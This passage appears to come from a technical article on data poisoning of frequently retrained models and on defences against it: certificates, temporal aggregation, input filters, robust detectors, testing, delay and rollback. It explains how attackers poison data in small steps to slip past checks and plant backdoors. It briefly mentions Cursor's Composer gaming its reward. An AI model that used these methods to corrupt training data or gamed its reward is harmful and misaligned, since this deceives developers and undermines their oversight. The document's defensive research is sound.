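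It would also be easy to stop one account from casting 200 votes. Bursztein recommends capping the number of examples each user can contribute, or giving less weight to users who contribute many. With a cap of ten votes per account, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which would cost more but probably not enough to stop a well-funded group.

### Who gains from shorter cycles

Frequent updates give an attacker more chances to correct mistakes, and the attacker sees each result before much else has changed. The attacker can also start with a few votes, stop as soon as the behaviour appears and return only if it fades. This keeps the number of suspicious votes low. Similarly, the attackers in bandit theory had to intervene less once the learner preferred their target.

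A short burst of poison also makes up a larger share of a small batch than of a large one. If 400 million requests a day arrive at a steady rate, 1,000 malicious ones make up 0.00025% of a day's requests but 0.003% of those in a two-hour cycle. The larger share may not have a larger lasting effect, because the next batch may be clean and can start to reverse the change.

Frequent retraining also gives the developer quicker feedback. Cursor treats each attempt by Composer to game its reward as something like a bug report, and can release a correction the same day. Frequent retraining also needs fresh data. Cursor tries to train each version on interactions with that version, so it has little reason to keep using old feedback. A poisoned vote then directly affects one update, whereas a vote kept in a permanent archive could affect every later model.

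But developers often take longer to recognise a problem than to release an update. OpenAI took about two days after the GPT-4o rollout to conclude that the model was misbehaving, and the full rollback took roughly another day. A product that updates every five hours could go through nine or ten versions in two days, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. The developer would then have to work out which version to restore.

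An attacker can also hide a large change by making it in small steps. Suppose a developer blocks any version that scores more than half a percentage point below the previous one on some test, and an attacker causes a loss of 0.1 points per update. With an update every five hours, the model loses more than three points in a week without failing the check. This is the boiling frog attack again, with a cycle of hours instead of weeks. The developer would detect the decline by also comparing each version with a much older one.

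Frequent updates help the defender most when honest users often encounter the poisoned behaviour and can recognise it as bad. If a coding assistant starts suggesting programs that crash, its users will reject them, and the next version will learn from those rejections. But users may keep accepting programs that skip a security check, because those programs run normally.

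## Defences against an attacker who keeps responding

Some defences against data poisoning come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no attacker within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage. Most certificates cover a single training run on a fixed dataset, but a retrained system goes through many training runs.

Suppose a certificate guarantees that one month's poison can shift a model's parameter by at most 0.1. If the owner trains a new model each month on that month's data alone, the guarantee applies to each model separately. If the owner keeps updating the same model, part of each shift carries over. When a fraction $r$ of it survives each month of further training, the total shift can approach

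$$0.1\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.9$ this is 1, ten times the limit for a single month. A growing archive causes a similar problem, because an attacker who plants 100 examples a month has planted 1,200 after a year. Wang and Feizi point out that many defences tolerate poison only up to about 0.1% of the dataset, and that someone who posts on the web or opens extra accounts can easily exceed that limit.

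The attacker can also respond to the defence itself. If the owner recalculates a filter from the data that passed the previous one, each poisoned example that passes loosens the next filter, as in the boiling frog attacks. An attacker who finds out which examples the filter rejected can send different ones next time. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that repeated practice against a data screen can defeat it.

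### Certificates for an attacker who watches the model

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for adaptive attackers by treating the learner as a random process. At each step the learner receives a poisoned example with probability $\epsilon$ and a clean one otherwise. The attacker knows every model so far and uses them to choose the poison from a permitted set $\mathcal{A}$. The next model depends only on the current model and the next example, so the attacker gains nothing by remembering older models.

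The attacker wants the highest long-run average damage,

$$\rho = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta_t)\right]$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ is the damage done by a model with parameters $\theta$. Nobody can test every possible strategy, but there is a way to limit them all at once. Take any function $\lambda(\theta)$, which can be thought of as a guess at how much future damage a model will lead to. Then

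$$\rho \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\; z \in \mathcal{A}} \Bigl\{\, \ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \,\Bigr\}$$

where $z$ is the poison and $\theta'$ is the next model. The expression in braces is the damage now plus the expected change in $\lambda$. If it can never exceed some number $B$, then the damage over $T$ steps is at most $TB$ minus the total change in $\lambda$. That total depends only on the first and last models, so it disappears from the long-run average. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for one that makes the limit low. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions, which keeps the calculation manageable.

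The simplest example is a learner that estimates the average of a stream of numbers by moving a little towards each one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

Suppose the true average is 0, the clean numbers have variance $s^2$, and a filter keeps the poison between $-R$ and $R$. The damage is the squared error, $\theta^2$. Bose and colleagues give a formula for any number of dimensions, which seems to contain a sign error, but the one-dimensional case follows directly from the general bound. With $\lambda(\theta) = a\theta^2$ and the best value of $a$, the limit is

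$$\rho \le \left(\sqrt{P} + \sqrt{P+Q}\right)^2, \qquad P = \left(\frac{(1-\eta)\,\epsilon R}{2-\eta}\right)^2, \qquad Q = \frac{\eta\,[\epsilon R^2 + (1-\epsilon)s^2]}{2-\eta}$$

In this example, the attacker supplies 5% of the numbers, with $R = 10$ and $s = 1$. The table compares the limit with the damage from an attacker who never looks at the model and always sends 10.

| Learning rate | Average error without an attack | Always sending 10 | Limit for any adaptive attacker |
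|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.550 | 0.713 |

At the lower rate, an attacker who watches the model can increase the damage by at most 9%. At the higher rate, the increase can reach about 30%, because the estimate moves around more and the attacker can exploit those movements. The slower learner is safer but takes about ten times as long to follow a real change in the average.

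A low learning rate can't remove all of the damage. At either rate, the attacker who always sends 10 pulls the estimate towards 0.5, which contributes 0.25 to the squared error. Regularisation can reduce this pull. With a penalty of strength $\sigma$ on large estimates, the update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta-\eta\sigma)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

Setting $\sigma = 1$ halves the pull to 0.25. But if the true average were 4, the estimate would settle at 2 without any attack. Bose and colleagues balance the two by choosing the settings $\phi$ that minimise

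$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\, b(\phi) + \kappa\, c(\phi) \,\bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the loss on clean data, $c$ is the certified limit, and $\kappa$ sets how much the owner cares about attacks. The owner doesn't know the future data, so they average over related datasets they already have.

Bose and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 random distributions of 20-dimensional data, tested it on 50 others, and reported much lower error under attack than with no defence. Their theory doesn't explain this result. Noise appears in only one term of their formula, and that term can't be negative, so adding noise can only raise the limit. The same is true in one dimension, where noise that averages to zero doesn't weaken the attacker's pull and adds errors of its own. The case for regularisation is therefore stronger than the case for noise.

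For linear classifiers, regularisation also limits how far any attacker can push the model. If no input is longer than 1, each update shrinks the parameters by a factor of $1-\sigma\eta$ and then adds at most $\eta$. A model of length $1/\sigma$ therefore can't grow any longer:

$$(1-\sigma\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sigma} + \eta = \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Bose and colleagues tested their certificates on pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. For handwritten 1s and 7s, they chose the settings using other pairs of digits, such as 4s and 9s. They then tried two attacks that used the current model's gradients and one that flipped labels. The damage always stayed below the certified limit. They ran similar tests on a simple model that predicts people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that badly chosen settings left it vulnerable.

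These certificates cover only linear classifiers and the estimation of averages, so they don't apply to a language model trained on the predicted ratings. They also assume that the clean data come from one unchanging source and that poison arrives at random moments. They don't cover an attacker who saves up poison and sends it in a burst, and the damage could be serious for a short period even if its long-run average is low.

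### Limiting when the attacker can act

Wang and Feizi base their guarantees on how early an attack began or how long it lasted, not on the amount of poison. Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a separate model on each month's data and predicts by a vote of the latest $k$ models.

An attack that began $\tau$ months before collection ended can affect only the latest $\tau$ models. A prediction is therefore safe if it leads by more than $\tau$ votes among the older models. Suppose 24 models vote on a headline's category and an attack began eight months before collection ended. Of the 16 older models, 13 predict "politics" and 3 predict "travel". Even if all eight newer models switch to "travel", "politics" still wins 13 to 11.

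The owner can also train each model on the latest $n$ months instead of one, but then each month's data influences $n$ models. An attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ of them. A six-month attack can affect up to 6 of the 24 models when $n = 1$ and 17 when $n = 12$, which is enough to outvote the rest.

Wang and Feizi tested this on their news headlines, which fall into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54% of the time. Using 24 monthly models instead lowered accuracy only slightly. A sizeable share of predictions was provably safe from attacks that began at most 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted at most 6 to 9 months.

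The defence requires little training because the owner adds only one model a month, but most of the votes come from old models. The effect on accuracy depends on the subject. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months of data instead of the latest month, accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel.

Bose and colleagues class Wang and Feizi's attacker as one-shot, but the guarantee covers any poison within the time limit, including poison that the attacker revised after watching earlier models. Adapting therefore doesn't help the attacker break the guarantee, as long as the earlier models didn't also change the clean data. Attacking for longer does help, because after 13 months the attacker could control 13 of the 24 votes.

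The guarantee also depends on dates the attacker can't falsify. A web page can display any date, and the content at an old address can change. The safest date is therefore the day the owner first collected that exact content.

### Four filters for online learning

An owner who updates a model continuously needs to decide whether to accept each example as it arrives. Wang and colleagues compared four filters for a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. With the standard logistic loss, an example with input $x$ and label $y$ (1 or −1) changes the model by

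$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta\, y\, x}{1 + e^{\,y\,\theta_t^\top x}}$$

Each example therefore pushes the model in the direction $yx$. An attacker who wants to reach a target model $\theta^*$ can send examples that push straight towards it, but must send weaker ones as the model gets close, to avoid overshooting. A filter stops the attacker if no combination of the examples it accepts can push the model towards $\theta^*$.

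| Filter | What it accepts | When poisoning is rapid | When no attack works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | Any input up to a certain length | Always | Never |
| Independent labelling | Inputs up to a certain length, with labels from a person or system the attacker doesn't control | The labels allow both weak and strong pushes towards the target | All accepted examples push within a convex region that excludes the target's direction |
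| Distance to centroid | Inputs close to the average of their class | The accepted region for either class extends past zero | The threshold is tight and both class averages push away from the target |
| Slab | Inputs close to the average of their class, measured only along the line between the two averages | The accepted region for either class extends past zero | Neither region reaches zero, and the target lies in the opposite direction to the correct one |

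Here "rapid" means that each halving of the remaining distance to the target takes about the same number of poisons.

A one-dimensional example shows why zero matters. Suppose the positive examples average 2 and the negative ones average −2. If the slab filter accepts inputs up to 1.5 from their class average, it accepts positive examples only between 0.5 and 3.5 and negative ones only between −3.5 and −0.5. All of these push the model towards the correct rule, so an attacker can't reverse that rule with any number of poisons. If the filter accepts inputs up to 2.5 from the average, the attacker can label an input of −0.5 as positive and push the model the wrong way.

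Wang and colleagues then tested three of the filters, leaving out independent labelling, against an adaptive attacker who supplied 10% of a stream and calculated each poisoned example from the current model. The data were medical records, handwritten digits, images of clothing and film reviews. The slab filter worked best overall. The length filter was the weakest, and on the film reviews the attacker could cause more mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

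Stricter filters weren't always better, because they also removed clean data and slowed learning. Errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. The results depend on the owner calculating the class averages from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter.

### Detectors that resist extreme data

A detector without a trusted starting set can instead use statistics that a minority of extreme values can't move far. ANTIDOTE, which Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed for the backbone network they had earlier attacked, takes this approach. Ordinary PCA relies on variance, which a few large surges can increase enormously. Nelson explains that ANTIDOTE instead measures spread with the median absolute deviation:

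$$\text{MAD} = \text{median}\,\bigl|\,r_i - \text{median}(r)\,\bigr|$$

The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 3. The distances from 3 are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and their median is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 changes neither median. An attacker has to control about half the values to make the median distance arbitrarily large. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alert threshold, so extreme traffic can't easily raise it.

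Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE performed about as well as ordinary PCA. When the attacker increased traffic on the links along a route by an average of 10%, PCA became much worse at telling attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse.

Nelson also tested both detectors against boiling frog attacks, and ANTIDOTE worked best when the attacker increased the extra traffic quickly. When the traffic grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE missed more attacks at first, but within a few weeks it was rejecting most of the extra traffic and began to recover. When the traffic grew by 1% or 2% a week, the number of missed attacks rose gradually and then seemed to level off.

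ANTIDOTE can still retrain every week, so it doesn't need to delay data collection. But a real change that affects only a minority of measurements may have little influence on it. The attackers used the same poisoning schemes against both detectors, so the tests don't show what someone could achieve by designing an attack specifically against medians.

### Drift detectors as targets

Other detectors look for signs that incoming data has changed and that a model needs new training data. In malware detection, for instance, a drift detector picks out programs that differ from the training data and sends them to human analysts, and the owner adds their findings to the training set. The analysts' review could also expose unusual poison, but the drift detector is itself a trained model that an attacker can target.

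In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier and a drift detector together. For the attack to succeed, the classifier had to label a malicious program harmless, and the program had to rank outside the drift detector's 500 most unusual. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training data and used substitute models to plan the attack. They could add altered harmless programs to the training data but couldn't mislabel them.

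Attacks could get past both systems, but adding more poison could reduce the success rate against CADE, a drift detector. CADE compresses each program into a short description from which it must be able to reconstruct the program. The attack was meant to place the descriptions of poisoned programs near those of harmless ones, but when there were too many poisoned programs, CADE had to spread their descriptions out to tell them apart. Programs containing the backdoor trigger then looked unusual again.

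Very large changes to a malicious program could also make CADE flag it as unusual. Such changes were less of a problem for the attacker with another detector, Transcendent, which scores programs by their distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless ones. Transcendent treats a program far into the harmless side as normal even if it resembles nothing in the training data.

Yang and colleagues tested one round of retraining. Over several rounds, an attacker could try different amounts of poison and keep the most effective, so the unexpected drop in success may not protect an owner for long. Human review also takes a lot of work. The 500 programs made up about 8% of a month's new programs in one dataset and 12% in the other.

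### Testing data before accepting it

An owner can measure what each example does to the model instead of looking for unusual examples. A defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) trains a spam filter with and without a new message and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably less accurate. Nelson tested RONI on inboxes of about 1,000 messages with 1% poison, and it caught every dictionary attack. In inboxes without poison, it removed only about 3% of the messages.

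RONI was much less effective against attacks aimed at one particular message, such as a rival's bid. It prevented some of them, but most still succeeded, probably because poison aimed at one message barely changes the results on the messages the owner uses for testing. A backdoor can also pass such a test, because ordinary test data don't contain its trigger.

An attacker who prepares the model gradually is also hard to catch this way. Pang and colleagues designed an accumulative attack in which each preparatory batch was meant to keep the model accurate until the final update. An owner can make such an attack harder by testing several batches together, but must then wait for them all to arrive.

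Testing also takes time. Running two training jobs for every message is practical for a small spam filter but not for a large language model. A developer could instead test whole batches, which would delay each batch by one training and evaluation run. If a batch failed, the developer would have to discard a lot of clean data along with the poison or search the batch for the cause.

### Delaying and sampling the data

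Holding back new data gives people time to find and remove poison before a model learns from it. This works best against a one-time attacker on a site with active editors, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommended holding Wikipedia snapshots for a day. It works badly on a website the attacker owns, where nobody else can correct the content.

Delay also slows an adaptive attacker's trial and error. Suppose a product retrains every five hours and starts holding users' feedback for a day before training on it. The attacker now waits at least 29 hours to see the effect of a vote, so 500 rounds take about 600 days instead of 104. The attacker can still send poison continuously, however, and the model can only learn from feedback that is at least a day old. This is a serious drawback for a company such as Cursor, which relies on fresh feedback.

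Collecting pages in an unpredictable order stops an attacker who relies on making an edit just before a snapshot. The data stays nearly as fresh, because the owner still collects every page within the same period. But poison that stays online will be there whenever the crawler arrives.

The owner can also train on a random sample of what they collect. In theory, as Blanc and Valiant proved, this can cancel the advantage of an attacker who reads a finite dataset before corrupting it, though it may require an enormous amount of extra data. Sampling doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the data, but it can increase the number of documents they need to plant. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and the owner keeps a random 10% of the data, the attacker has to plant about 2,500. The owner also has to discard 90% of the clean data or wait ten times as long to collect the same amount.

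### Keeping a trusted reference

The owner can compare new data with a set of verified examples, which the attacker can't gradually change. An attacker who supplies a share $v$ of a centroid detector's data can normally push its centre up to $v/(1-v)$ radii. If the owner accepts only points within one radius of a fixed, trusted centre, the limit falls to $v$ radii, the same as for an attacker who always sends the same point.

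An attacker who supplies all the data could move the centre without limit if there were no reference, but the reference limits the movement to one radius, however many times the detector retrains. The reference makes almost no difference when the attacker supplies only a small share of the data.

A fixed reference stops gradual attacks that need to move the model a long way. It doesn't stop poison that looks normal from the start, including many backdoors, and it eventually flags real changes as suspicious. The sharp fall in accuracy that Wang and Feizi saw on world news suggests that a reference set for news would need frequent updates, while one for travel could last much longer. Every update gives the attacker a chance to get poison into the reference. An owner can reduce that risk by having people verify the new examples, but this limits how many the owner can add and how quickly.

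### Rolling back

If these measures fail, the owner can restore a version of the model from before the attack began, if one was kept. This works against any attacker whose effect the owner eventually notices, but it discards everything the model has learned since that version. The owner must also remove the poison from stored data, or the next model will learn from it again.

Temporal aggregation makes some of this easier. If each model uses one month of data and the owner discovers that March was poisoned, they can drop March's model from the vote and keep the others. Hu and Duan's check for continual learning automates rollback by discarding two consecutive updates that differ too much, though it relies on attacks being rare.

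Wang and Feizi suggest combining a quick rollback with a defence that makes each attack take a long time. Suppose an attacker must poison the data for nine months to change a model's behaviour, and the owner notices and reverses the change within a week. The attacker gets at most a week of benefit from nine months of work. If the owner also blocks the source of the poison, the attacker has to start again with new accounts or websites. But a quick rollback depends on someone noticing the change, and an owner may not see a backdoor until an attacker uses it.
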